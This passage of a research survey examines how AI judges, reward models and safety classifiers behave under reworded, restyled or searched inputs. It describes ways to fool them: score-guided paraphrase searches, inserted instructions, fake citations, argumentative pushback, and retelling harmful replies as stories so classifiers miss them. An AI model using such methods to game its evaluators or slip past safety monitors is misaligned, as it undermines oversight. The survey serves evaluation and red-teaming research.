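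The check concentrated on the four changes most likely to do damage: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples and found five failures, or about 0.2%. The failures affected words that were essential to the logic of a question. Splitting or altering "greater than" can change a question's meaning, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities unclear.

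The 0.2% failure rate is GPT-5's figure, and people seem to have been stricter. Three experts labeled a smaller sample, with raw agreement of 89.2%. They could disagree only if someone reported a change, so at least one expert must have done so in roughly one example in ten or more. Either the experts were much stricter than GPT-5, or the sample included deliberately bad examples, as a separate check of paraphrases in the same paper did. GPT-5 matched the human labels 94% of the time, and the remaining 6% is thirty times the failure rate that this comparison is meant to support.

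*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that call software tools. A language model scored 196 altered requests and tool descriptions from 1 to 5 for equivalence to the originals, and none scored 2 or lower. But one rewrite that scored 3 changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a model that took the new wording literally could supply 100 where the tool expected 10. Even if none of 196 random examples had failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

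Weng and colleagues ran the most careful of these checks, on their reworded safety policies. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved all six features of the policy. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites intended as equivalent passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed too.

The annotators also saw rewrites designed to shift the policy slightly, for example by weakening "must not" to "should avoid". They still rated 30% of these as preserving all six features. The rewriting model may have failed to make the intended changes, or the annotators may have missed them.

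Even a rewrite strictly certified as equivalent can be disputed. In one worked example of an equivalent rewrite, a ban on sharing "private information" without "verified authorization" becomes a ban on disclosing "confidential data" without "confirmed consent". But an employer might authorize a disclosure to which the person concerned never consented. The two rules agree in most cases, but a search for a change of verdict would target the cases where they differ.

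### Whether an audit of random rewrites covers searched ones

An audit of random rewrites estimates the share of a generator's rewrites that change which verdict is correct. That share is likely to be higher among the rewrites a search returns, because the search selects those on which the judge changed its verdict, and a good judge does so most readily when the meaning has changed.

Suppose that a share $b$ of candidate rewrites really do alter the correct verdict, and that the judge notices with probability $s$. On the valid rewrites, let its flip rate be $r$. Among all the rewrites that flip the verdict, the share that are not the judge's fault is

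$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)r}.$$

Suppose $b = 0.2\%$, as in the GPT-5 audit, and $s = 90\%$. If the judge flips on 5% of valid rewrites, only 3.5% of the apparent failures are false alarms. If it flips on 0.1% of valid rewrites, 64% of the apparent failures are false alarms. The same audited set of rewrites would therefore be adequate for measuring a fragile judge but not for finding the remaining faults of a robust one.

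Searching longer makes this worse. With $b = 0.2\%$, a search that tries 100 candidates for an item has an 18% chance of finding at least one that changes the correct verdict, and 1,000 candidates raise the chance to 86%. This assumes that bad rewrites are spread evenly over the items. The five failures that Romanou and colleagues found came from only two benchmarks and two types of change, so in practice some items would probably have many bad rewrites and most would have few.

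Adding an automatic check to the search and discarding any candidate that fails it only partly solves the problem, because the checker is also a model that makes errors. The search then selects texts that both flip the judge's verdict and wrongly pass the check. TextFooler used such a check to reject candidates whose sentence-level similarity to the original was too low, but people still rated the remaining ones well below 4. A stronger checker helps, but its error rate on random rewrites doesn't measure its error rate on rewrites that a search has selected.

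Some changes need little checking. Romanou and colleagues put five quotation marks before and after each question, which can't reasonably alter the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 62.0% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 78.6% to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models were answering questions rather than judging, but the same kind of change can be made to a judge's input. A tester can try every change in a small set of this kind, as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations, and treat every resulting flip as a fault after accounting for jitter. However, someone trying to fool a judge has no reason to use only the changes in that set.

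For freer rewrites, people have to check what the search returns. Weng and colleagues did something close to this with rewrites that were not found by search, which they describe as non-adversarial. They chose pairs for annotation partly by whether the verdict had flipped, so annotators saw both flips and stable cases. They present their results as a complement to worst-case tests. In a test of searched rewrites, annotators would need to see rewrites that flipped the verdict mixed with rewrites that didn't, without knowing which were which. If they reject many more of the flips than of the other rewrites, the search has been finding changes of meaning, and the judge deserves credit for detecting them.

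## AI judges under rewrites made without reference to the judge

Several groups have tested AI judges with random rewrites, much as ImageNet-C tests classifiers. They use the same list of changes for every judge and average the results.

### What the testers rewrote

Two of the tests are for reward models. *reWordBench* is based on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model is right if it gives the better answer the higher score. *reWordBench* applies 28 types of change to the prompts, the answers or both, including paraphrase, typos, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code. It usually changes both answers in the same way, because a model might fairly lower the score of one answer for a stylistic change such as added quotation marks, but the same change to both shouldn't alter their ranking. It tests ten reward models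 from the top of the RewardBench rankings, plus GPT-4o.

A few of the 28 changes are closer to attempts to mislead than to noise. One puts the better answer in front of the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Another adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the incorrect one. But nobody tuned these changes to a particular model, and the researchers expect that changes learned by attacking a model would do more damage.

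Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models with five changes to the prompt and five to the answers. They measured confidence instead of counting wrong rankings. If a reward model gives the better answer a score of $r_1$ and the worse one $r_2$, its confidence in the correct ranking is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

For each type of change, they calculated how far this number dropped on each item, then divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether chance could explain the result, they repeatedly reversed the signs of randomly chosen drops and checked how often the altered data gave an effect as large as the real one. This method can detect a weakness before any ranking changes, but it doesn't measure how many rankings changed.

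The other three tests are mainly for general-purpose language models that write out a verdict: *Judge Reliability Harness*, from the RAND Corporation, the 880-item benchmark on which Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges, and the safety-policy test by Weng and colleagues. (*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* also rewords instructions, with five versions of each.)

| Test | What changes | Rewrites per item | Jitter subtracted? |
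|---|---|---|---|
| *reWordBench* | Prompt, answers or both | One of each applicable type, out of 28 | No |
| Zang and colleagues | Prompt or answers | One of each of 10 types | No |
| *Judge Reliability Harness* | Answer | One of each of up to 6 types | No, but measured separately |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Instruction | One pair of wordings | Yes |
| Weng and colleagues | Safety policy | Five, of which three are certified as equivalent | Yes |

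One rewrite of each type per item is enough to estimate an average failure rate. Finding out whether the failures cluster on a few fragile items takes at least two independent rewrites of the same type, as in the calculation for rotated pictures. These tests also lack the five severity levels of ImageNet-C, so they can't show whether a judge fails gradually or suddenly as a change gets stronger. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* is closer to ImageNet-C in this respect. It adds spelling and punctuation errors by fixed rules at a set intensity, and anyone can reproduce the same noisy text.

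### How much judges disagree with themselves

Jitter matters little for most of the reward models, which compute a score directly instead of choosing words at random. For judges that write out a verdict, it can be as large as the effect under study. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random, and still found jitter. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with themselves averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between answers, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

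The averages cover a wide range. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each judge the identical prompt twice, and the share of matching verdicts ran from 63% to 100% across 98 combinations of judge and task. About a third of the combinations scored 99% or higher. The four small open models in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) changed none of their verdicts when the researchers repeated 100 comparisons exactly. The same models changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and random variation between runs can't explain any of those changes.

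Jitter also depends on how people use the judge. In tests by Weng and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with itself 0.7% of the time under one safety policy and 7.6% under another. Bellibatlu and colleagues had the same model rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Its agreement with itself was 99.8% when they sent the items directly, but 68.4% when an agent program submitted them in batches of fifty. The measured effect of rewording was also smaller with the agent program, at 12.4 percentage points instead of 20.6, even though the judge was less consistent across wordings.

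A little algebra explains how noise can hide sensitivity to wording. Suppose a judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other. The chance that two verdicts match across the wordings is $\sum_k p_k q_k$. The chance that two verdicts match under the same wording, averaged over both wordings, is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2+q_k^2)$. Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract the second from the first, which gives

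$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2.$$

A judge that always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other loses the full 100 points. But if the rewording moves the judge's chance of a "yes" from 60% to 40%, it loses only 4 points. Squaring the differences makes a moderate shift in a noisy judge look small.

Weng and colleagues use a slightly different correction, which may understate how much rewrites affect noisy judges. They repeat only the original policy and take the majority verdict of three runs as the reference. Suppose a judge departs from its usual verdict on a small share $\varepsilon$ of runs, whatever the wording. Two runs then disagree about $2\varepsilon$ of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three only about $\varepsilon$ of the time. If the flip rate compares each new verdict with that majority, a harmless rewrite has an excess flip rate of about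 $\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon = -\varepsilon$ instead of zero.

This affects how to read the best result in their study. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only flagship model they tested, had an excess flip rate of $-0.8\%$ on the rewrites certified as equivalent, so the rewrites seemed to have no effect. Its jitter was 6.3%, however, and by this calculation a harmless rewrite would have scored about $-3\%$. The result therefore leaves room for a real effect of around two percentage points. (The bias disappears if all the jitter comes from a few items on which the judge is close to tossing a coin.)

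### Which changes do the most harm

Like the image classifiers, AI judges are much more robust to some changes than to others. One of the largest effects in *reWordBench* comes from the layout of mathematical answers. In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the better answer gives its result in a typeset box, and the worse answer gives it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats can lower a reward model's ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%, although the mathematics is unchanged. So part of the original accuracy came from the model relying on formatting rather than checking the calculations.

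Paraphrase usually reduced accuracy less than the other changes did. In tests of an ordinary reward model, which served as the baseline for a training experiment, paraphrase reduced accuracy on chat items by 5.0 percentage points, compared with an average of 15.9 for the other changes. On reasoning items, the losses were 4.9 and 21.9 points. On safety items, paraphrase did more harm, reducing accuracy by 11.8 points, compared with 9.1 for the other changes.

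*Judge Reliability Harness* reports a similar pattern, in which changes of layout (extra blank lines, extra spaces and indentation) generally do more harm than paraphrase. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The harness scores a judge by how often its verdict matches the expected one, and includes a test on exact copies of the original answers. Averaged over the four judges and the three layout changes, the scores were:

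| Benchmark | Exact copies | Layout changes | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade (student essays, scored from 1 to 6) | 37.5% | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 68.2% | 55.6% | 71.7% |
| FORTRESS (dangerous misuse) | 83.3% | 78.3% | 57.5% |

On the essays, the judges did worse on exact copies than on answers with a changed layout, so the low layout score there is weak evidence about the effect of layout. On FORTRESS, paraphrase did far more harm than layout changes. Only HarmBench clearly fits the claim. Most tests also had only ten items. If a judge gets five out of ten right, its true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Averaging over four judges helps less than it seems to, because all four saw the same items.

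Zang and colleagues found nearly the reverse. On chat items, translating the answers into another language significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, and replacing words with synonyms did the same to 20. An irrelevant web link after the prompt affected 13 models, typos affected 11, longer answers affected four, and extra spaces around punctuation affected three. Zang and colleagues count 21 models as failing on chat, but their published scores include at least one significant loss for 22.

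Translation and synonym swaps are also the changes most likely to alter an answer's meaning or the quality of its writing. Zang and colleagues call them semantically equivalent in one place but say in another that they alter the "semantic core" of the response. A reward model's confidence in a translated answer may also drop because the model handles the second language less well. Translating an answer and giving it a detailed, structured layout affected only 11 models, half as many as translation alone, so the effects of the changes don't simply add.

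Confidence fell only slightly on mathematics and code items in this test. This is consistent with the drop from 95% to 73% in *reWordBench*, because none of the ten changes in this test gives the wrong answer the format that usually marks the right one. A general list of changes can miss a shortcut that a more specific list exposes.

The human-certified rewrites that Weng and colleagues used are the most likely to preserve meaning. They changed the sentence structure, swapped words for synonyms, or moved exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. Synonym swaps changed the fewest verdicts for all five judges. Moving the exceptions changed the most for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, at 6.4% and 9.1% of verdicts beyond jitter. For Gemini 3 Flash, changing the sentence structure had the largest effect, at 10.4%. Human checking may explain why synonyms had so little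 effect here and so much in *Reward Auditor*, but the judges and tasks differ too.

These judges' verdicts did depend on the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all of them from "unsafe" to "safe". But a verdict that flips under an equivalent rewrite can also correct a mistake. In one of their examples, an agent refused a clearly illegal request, and a judge marked the record "unsafe" on every run until a rewrite moved the policy's exceptions to the front. The judge then marked it "safe", which seems correct.

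The form of the verdict can affect agreement as much as the rewrite does. Averaged over the judges steady enough to interpret, rewording the instruction reduced agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on preferences between two responses and 3.4 on the relevance of two passages. Coherence is the only one of the four with a five-point scale, and when Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed that scale to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points.

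Most of the excess therefore comes from having more answers to choose from, and the typical change is a single point on the scale. The smaller losses on two-way choices may understate the effect, because a judge can go from near certainty to barely preferring one answer without changing its verdict, and a yes-or-no test would not record that shift. Bellibatlu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether their forty pairs of instructions call for the same judgment.

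Effects are larger when a rewrite changes something that could reasonably affect the verdict. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every general-purpose language model tested, including Opus with extended reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed most verdicts. Neither rewrite strictly preserves meaning, since a citation adds evidence if it is real, and a person might also mark down an angry answer. But an invented citation deserves no credit, and a current judge that rewards one makes a mistake that people can easily exploit.

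### Do the rankings hold?

The classifier reward model that ranked first among the seven in *reWordBench* lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. The original ranking still carries some information, because the leader kept first place ten times and would have done so only about four times if each change had shuffled the seven models at random. Some of the reordering may also be among models so close in accuracy that a small difference changes the leader.

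The figures from Weng and colleagues show how little a single ranking can mean. They ran the test again later with six repeats per item, then tried a second safety policy and a third collection of agent records. The excess flip rates on the certified rewrites were:

| Judge | First run | Later run | Second policy | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.1% | 1.1% | 6.1% | −0.9% |
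| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash went from clearly the worst to about average between the first two runs. Weng and colleagues attribute differences between the runs to updates by the companies that host the models. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate of these four under the first policy and the highest under the second. Some of these changes are due to chance, since most of the estimates are based on 150 to 250 records and gaps of two or three percentage points are within the likely error.

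How unusable replies are counted can matter more than any of this. Gemini 3 Flash often replied in a broken format that the researchers' program couldn't read. Leaving those replies out gives the 7.6% flip rate in the first run, while counting each as a flip gives 26.6%.

Different judges also mostly failed on different records. For any two judges, both flipped on fewer than 20% of the records where at least one did. This suggests that the rewrites exposed quirks of each model more than a shared set of hard cases, although noise in the verdicts would also reduce the overlap.

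Rewrites don't cause all of this instability. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by their chance-corrected agreement with the benchmarks' labels, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly scored highest on the essays and lowest on FORTRESS, though the small samples make any ranking doubtful.

There is some evidence that these differences matter when developers train on a judge's scores. Zang and colleagues took ten of their reward models and trained two language models with each, one on clean data and one on data containing the same kinds of changes. GPT-5 then compared the two. The more the changes had degraded a reward model in the audit, the worse the language model trained on changed data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, they had picked five low-risk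 and five high-risk reward models, and leaving out the middle makes a correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26. The result also depends on GPT-5, another AI judge, which they told to ignore style, format and language.

### Do stronger judges do better?

On ImageNet-C, better networks made fewer errors largely because they also made fewer errors on clean pictures. Results for judges are more mixed. In *reWordBench*, small and large reward models, from roughly 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, had similar drops. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, and found no steady gain with size. After rewording, the 8-billion-parameter version lost 3.2 points on relevance, the 14-billion version 0.4 and the 32-billion version 3.6. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Llama 4 Maverick tended to do best, at a fraction of the price of the other three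 judges.

Some newer models look steadier. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest excess flip rate in its study. Among the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost the least overall. It lost 6.2 points on coherence, while an older Gemini Flash lost 29.8. But Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least steady of the 16, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 points on coherence, nearly as many as the 20.6 lost by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus ran at its default temperature because it doesn't accept another setting. Vendor, size, age and training all vary together in these comparisons, so they can't isolate the effect of capability.

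Many of the judges are also out of date. *Judge Reliability Harness* uses GPT-4o from May 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, with Claude Opus 4.5 replacing Sonnet on one benchmark. The judges in the policy study are newer, but four of the five are small, cheap models. Bellibatlu and colleagues included recent models from Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers, but none from OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all since released newer generations, which may be more consistent or just have different quirks.

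A reward model can pass tests of this kind and still fail on a simple rewording. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was one of only four reward models in *Reward Auditor* with no significant loss of confidence on chat items under any of the ten changes. *reWordBench* includes an example in which the same model reverses its preference between two answers after a change to a few words that preserves the meaning.

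## AI judges under rewrites selected because they move the verdict

Most tests that use random rewrites on AI judges try only one rewrite of each type per item. Someone who wants a better grade can write fifty versions of an answer and submit whichever scores best. A judge's average flip rate puts only a very loose upper limit on how often this will work.

### A 5% flip rate and fifty tries

Suppose a judge flips on 5% of single random rewrites, averaged over many items. The worst-of-$k$ bounds from the tests on rotated pictures apply here too, since they only require independent draws. For $W_{50}$, the share of items that flip at least once in 50 draws, they give

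$$0.05 \;\le\; W_{50} \;\le\; 1-0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

At the lower limit, the judge's verdict flips on every rewrite for 5% of items and never flips for the rest. At the upper limit, it flips on one rewrite in twenty for every item. A test with one rewrite per item can't distinguish these two cases.

A second independent rewrite of each item helps show how many items can flip. Suppose each rewrite alone flips the verdict on 5% of items, and both flip it on 2.5%. Then items that flip under the first rewrite flip under the second only half the time, so the flips can't all come from a few items that always flip. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least $0.05^2/0.025$, or 10%, of all items must be able to flip.

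The upper limit falls as well. Of the 95% of items that survive the first rewrite, 2.6% flip on the second. Each draw removes mostly fragile items, so no later draw can be expected to flip more than 2.6% of those that remain. After 50 draws, at most 74% of items will have flipped. The same reasoning works for longer tests:

| Rewrites per item | Result | Share of items flipping at least once in 50 draws |
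|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% flip | 5% to 92% |
| 2 | 2.5% flip both times | 10% to 74% |
| 10 | 15% flip at least once | 15% to 48% |

These ranges assume that the tester knows the rates exactly. In a test of 200 items, 2.5% is five items, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5.7%. The formula also assumes that the rewrites are independent. It doesn't strictly apply if a tester asks a language model for ten different paraphrases in one reply, because the model will tend to make each one unlike the others.

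Testing only borderline cases would miss many verdict flips. In the safety-policy study by Weng and colleagues, between 18% and 43% of the flips for each of the four smaller judges came from rewrites certified as equivalent, on records that human annotators had found clear-cut.

### Searching a noisy judge

A search for rewrites that flip a verdict will also find flips that happen at random, which the calculation so far has counted as effects of the wording. A judge unaffected by wording that randomly departs from its usual verdict on 2% of runs would flip at least once in 50 tries on 64% of items. Subtracting the 2% random flip rate, which is the right correction for a single rewrite, would leave an apparent effect of 62 percentage points that is entirely noise. A fair comparison would also submit the unchanged text 50 times and count how often at least one verdict differs.

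Yagubyan's repeated trials come close to this control. Over 50 runs on the same pairs of answers, one judge gave at least one minority verdict on 21 of the 29 pairs and the other on 19. A worst-of-50 test without any rewriting would therefore have shown a failure rate of roughly 70% on these closely matched pairs, though part of that came from changing the order of the answers.

Judges vary widely in how much noise a search can pick up. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5% to 10%. By the worst-of-$k$ bound, noise alone could flip Haiku's verdict within 50 tries on at most about 6% of comparisons. For Sonnet, noise could flip the verdict on most comparisons in the same number of tries.

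Noise also clusters on certain items. On the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average flip rate of 4.9%, but the rate was about 40% among the comparisons where its verdict changed at all during the ten runs. These figures imply that its verdict changed on only about one comparison in eight. A search against that judge would find random flips mostly on close comparisons.

This noise barely affected Gemini's overall leaderboard. The models in the top places were the same in all ten runs, because random errors largely cancel in an average over hundreds of items. Taking the best of many tries instead selects the errors that favor the answer. This also happens with numerical scores. If a judge's scores for one unchanged answer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of 50 scores will be about 1.1 points above the average.

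A simple remedy is to discard the verdict used to select a rewrite, then run the judge several more times on both that rewrite and the original. Yagubyan's results suggest how many runs this takes. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and 15 on the most variable questions.

A search can select a judge's errors even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. Safety researchers often attack a chatbot many times and count a success if an AI judge flags any of its replies as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that in one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after correction for the judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time. Requiring three flagged replies reduces this to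 8%. The paper recommends collecting several positive verdicts before concluding that an attack worked.

### When a search learns from the scores

The worst-of-$k$ formula applies to rewrites drawn at random. A search that uses each score to choose the next rewrite can find verdict flips that random draws would almost never find.

Suppose an answer has 30 places where either of two wordings would do, and in each place one wording gets a slightly higher score from the judge. The verdict flips only if at least 26 of the 30 places have the higher-scoring wording. About one random combination in 34,000 does, so the flip rate is 0.003%, and 50 random rewrites have a 0.15% chance of including a flip. But a search that uses the judge's score and tests one place at a time will find a flip within about 30 tries.

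This example depends on the judge returning a detailed score. If it returns only a verdict, the search can't detect small improvements that leave the verdict unchanged. A search can also try rewrites that the tester's paraphrasing model would never produce, so sampling from that model, however many times, won't show how the judge handles them.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) tested three language models as reviewers of research papers. Paraphrases guided by earlier scores raised the ratings much more than the same number of unguided ones, while human raters judged that both kinds preserved the meaning about equally well. Choosing paraphrases that scored well by chance can't explain all of this gain, because paraphrases chosen using one reviewer's scores also raised the ratings from the other reviewers, whose random errors played no part in the selection.

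### Restyled answers

Tests that search for rewrites that change a judge's verdict are useful here only if the rewrites leave the correct verdict unchanged. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) checked this unusually well, although its rewrites were not found by such a search. It tested four safety judges on 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful. Another language model rewrote each reply as bullet points, as a formal news report and as a story. People then labeled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time.

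The judges missed the following numbers of the 50 harmful replies:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful replies when they were told as stories. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, which is weaker evidence because a net change of five replies could be chance. The story style also made these two judges and ShieldGemma flag fewer safe replies, so it seems to have made them more lenient in general. LLaMA Guard, by contrast, wrongly flagged nine safe replies instead of six.

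Eiras and colleagues chose the three styles in advance, so these count as random rewrites. Averaged over the three styles in the table, the HarmBench classifier missed about 12 harmful replies. Selecting the most damaging style would raise that to 18, and selecting the worst style separately for each reply would give at least 18. These judges are small models from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

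### Inserted text and replaced answers

Many studies of attacks on judges change the meaning of the answer, either by adding text, such as an instruction to the judge, or by replacing the answer entirely. A judge whose verdict moves under such a change has a serious security problem, but the result doesn't measure how the judge handles two wordings of the same answer.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on grading students' short answers to science questions. The model rejected over 90% of the fixed, handwritten strings that replaced students' answers, some of which were designed to persuade the grader. Random changes to real answers lowered its accuracy, and swapping words for synonyms did the most damage. Paraphrasing made little difference or helped slightly.

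The two tests of this grader use different perturbation sets and measure different things, so they don't establish that it resists attacks but not noise, which would reverse the usual pattern for image classifiers. A fixed string doesn't answer the question, so rejecting it is the correct verdict. Nobody adjusted the strings to this grader's responses, so the test didn't involve a search.

The synonym result is also ambiguous. Deng and colleagues examined two answers that the grader marked wrong after a swap, and found that a grader could reject such an answer because the new words had changed its meaning or broken its grammar, in which case the grader may have been right. Their accuracy figure doesn't separate such cases from real mistakes, so the grader could be much less sensitive to harmless synonyms than the drop in accuracy suggests.

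Even without these problems, a study would need to test several judges to see whether those that do well on one kind of robustness test also do well on the other. With one judge, a difference between the two results may only mean that one test was harder.

### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

Researchers were able to compare hundreds of image classifiers on both corruption and adversarial tests. No published study seems to score the same set of AI judges on both single random rewrites and rewrites found by searching for ones that change the verdict, and then report the correlation, though a few studies come close.

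The closest study is *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, five judges reviewed research papers before and after style changes that were either picked at random or chosen using the judge's earlier scores. The average score rose by 0.1 to 1.9 points with random changes and by 0.2 to 2.2 points with guided ones. The paper doesn't report the correlation between the two sets of increases, but its published averages imply that it is above 0.99.

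That figure is much less informative than it looks. The random version also kept its best result from many attempts, so the correlation compares two searches. Each judge's two rises are measured from the same initial score, so any error in that score pushes both in the same direction. Two of the three judges with small rises also began with high scores, which left less room for a rise. The check on meaning was automatic, and a reviewer might reasonably give a better-written paper a higher score.

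The experiment suggests that repeated tries can produce most of the effect without much guidance, because using the judge's earlier scores added only 0.04 to 0.32 points. This seems to conflict with Kaneko's finding that unguided paraphrases had little effect. But the random style changes were more varied than ordinary paraphrases, and the procedure built on its earlier successes instead of starting over each time. How well a judge's weakness to random rewrites predicts its weakness to a search may therefore depend on what counts as a random rewrite.

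Eiras and colleagues also tested all four judges by inserting text into the replies. The HarmBench classifier, which the story style had hurt most, was the least affected overall. WildGuard had missed only six harmful replies written as stories, but some of the inserted text made it miss all 50. LLaMA Guard, which restyling had affected least, was also less affected than WildGuard here, though it missed up to 14 replies. So doing well on restyled answers didn't guarantee doing well on other changes. But the insertions weren't meaning-preserving rewrites or found by a search, and four judges are too few to establish a trend.

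A judge can also be easy to sway by argument even if its verdicts are stable when nobody challenges them. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between pairs of answers. Their choices were very stable when the researchers repeated the question or neutrally asked for a second look. But when the researchers argued for the rejected answer, the judges reversed 49% of their decisions.

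The answers stayed the same, so this tested the effect of the conversation, not of rewrites. It's also unclear whether the arguments persuaded the judges. When Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the first verdict, the judges still changed 19% of their decisions, but they moved toward that answer no more often than after a neutral request. The challenge may only have made their decisions less stable.

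Outside judging, *PSF-Med* (2026) compared two measures of how consistently medical vision-language models answer reworded questions about images. These were the share of questions where at least one paraphrase changed the answer and the average rate of disagreement between paraphrases. They had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order. The high correlation is unsurprising, since both measures use the same fixed set of paraphrases, none of which came from a search for wordings that change the answer.

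In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) measured average sensitivity and worst-case instability in 16 language models answering medical questions, using rewrites that had passed an automatic check of meaning, backed by a clinical expert's audit. A similar study of judges would need to add a real search for rewrites that move the verdict, then rerun the judge on each rewrite the search selected.

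The comparison would also need many judges. With five, two unrelated sets of scores have about a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.88, positive or negative. With twenty, that threshold falls to 0.44. The search for rewrites would have to stop while the judges still differed. If it flipped nearly every verdict for every judge, the comparison would have the same floor effect as comparisons of image classifiers under strong attacks.

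## Whether the image remedies work for judges

To make image classifiers more robust, developers have trained them on random changes, trained them on changes found by a search, and averaged their output over many altered copies of the input. Researchers have tried all three remedies on language models that score or classify text. Only averaging comes with a guarantee, which for text covers a narrow set of changes.

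### Training on paraphrases

Training an image classifier on random changes usually protects it against similar changes but does little against a search, unless the set of changes is as small as a range of rotations and shifts. *reWordBench* includes a similar experiment on reward models. The researchers started with prompts $x$ and responses $y$ that already had a score $s$, asked another language model to paraphrase each response, and trained a reward model to minimize the average of

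$$(RM(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde y))^2,$$

where $RM$ is the model's score and $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase. The first term penalizes wrong scores. The second penalizes the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, and $\alpha$, usually 10 here, sets the weight of that penalty.

On Chat Hard, the benchmark's subtler conversations, the penalty reduced the average loss of accuracy under the benchmark's changes from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7. Using the paraphrases only as extra training examples, with the same scores as the originals, reduced it to 12.9. But part of the improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text:

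| Items | Original text, ordinary training | Original text, with penalty | Changed text, ordinary training | Changed text, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the penalized model's accuracy rose by 3.6 points on changed text and fell by 4.2 points on the original text. The gap between the two narrowed, but more than half of the narrowing came from the lower accuracy on the original text. On safety items, the penalized model did worse on both the original and the changed text.

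The benefit extended beyond paraphrase. On Chat Hard, the loss from paraphrase barely fell (from 6.6 points to 6.4), while the average loss from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The loss from putting the better answer in front of the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, fell from 57.3 points without the penalty to 16.9 at the usual setting, and to 8.1 with $\alpha$ doubled. Perhaps the penalty makes the model rely less on surface features in general. That would also explain the lower accuracy on the original text, since some of the ordinary model's accuracy came from features such as the layout of mathematical answers.

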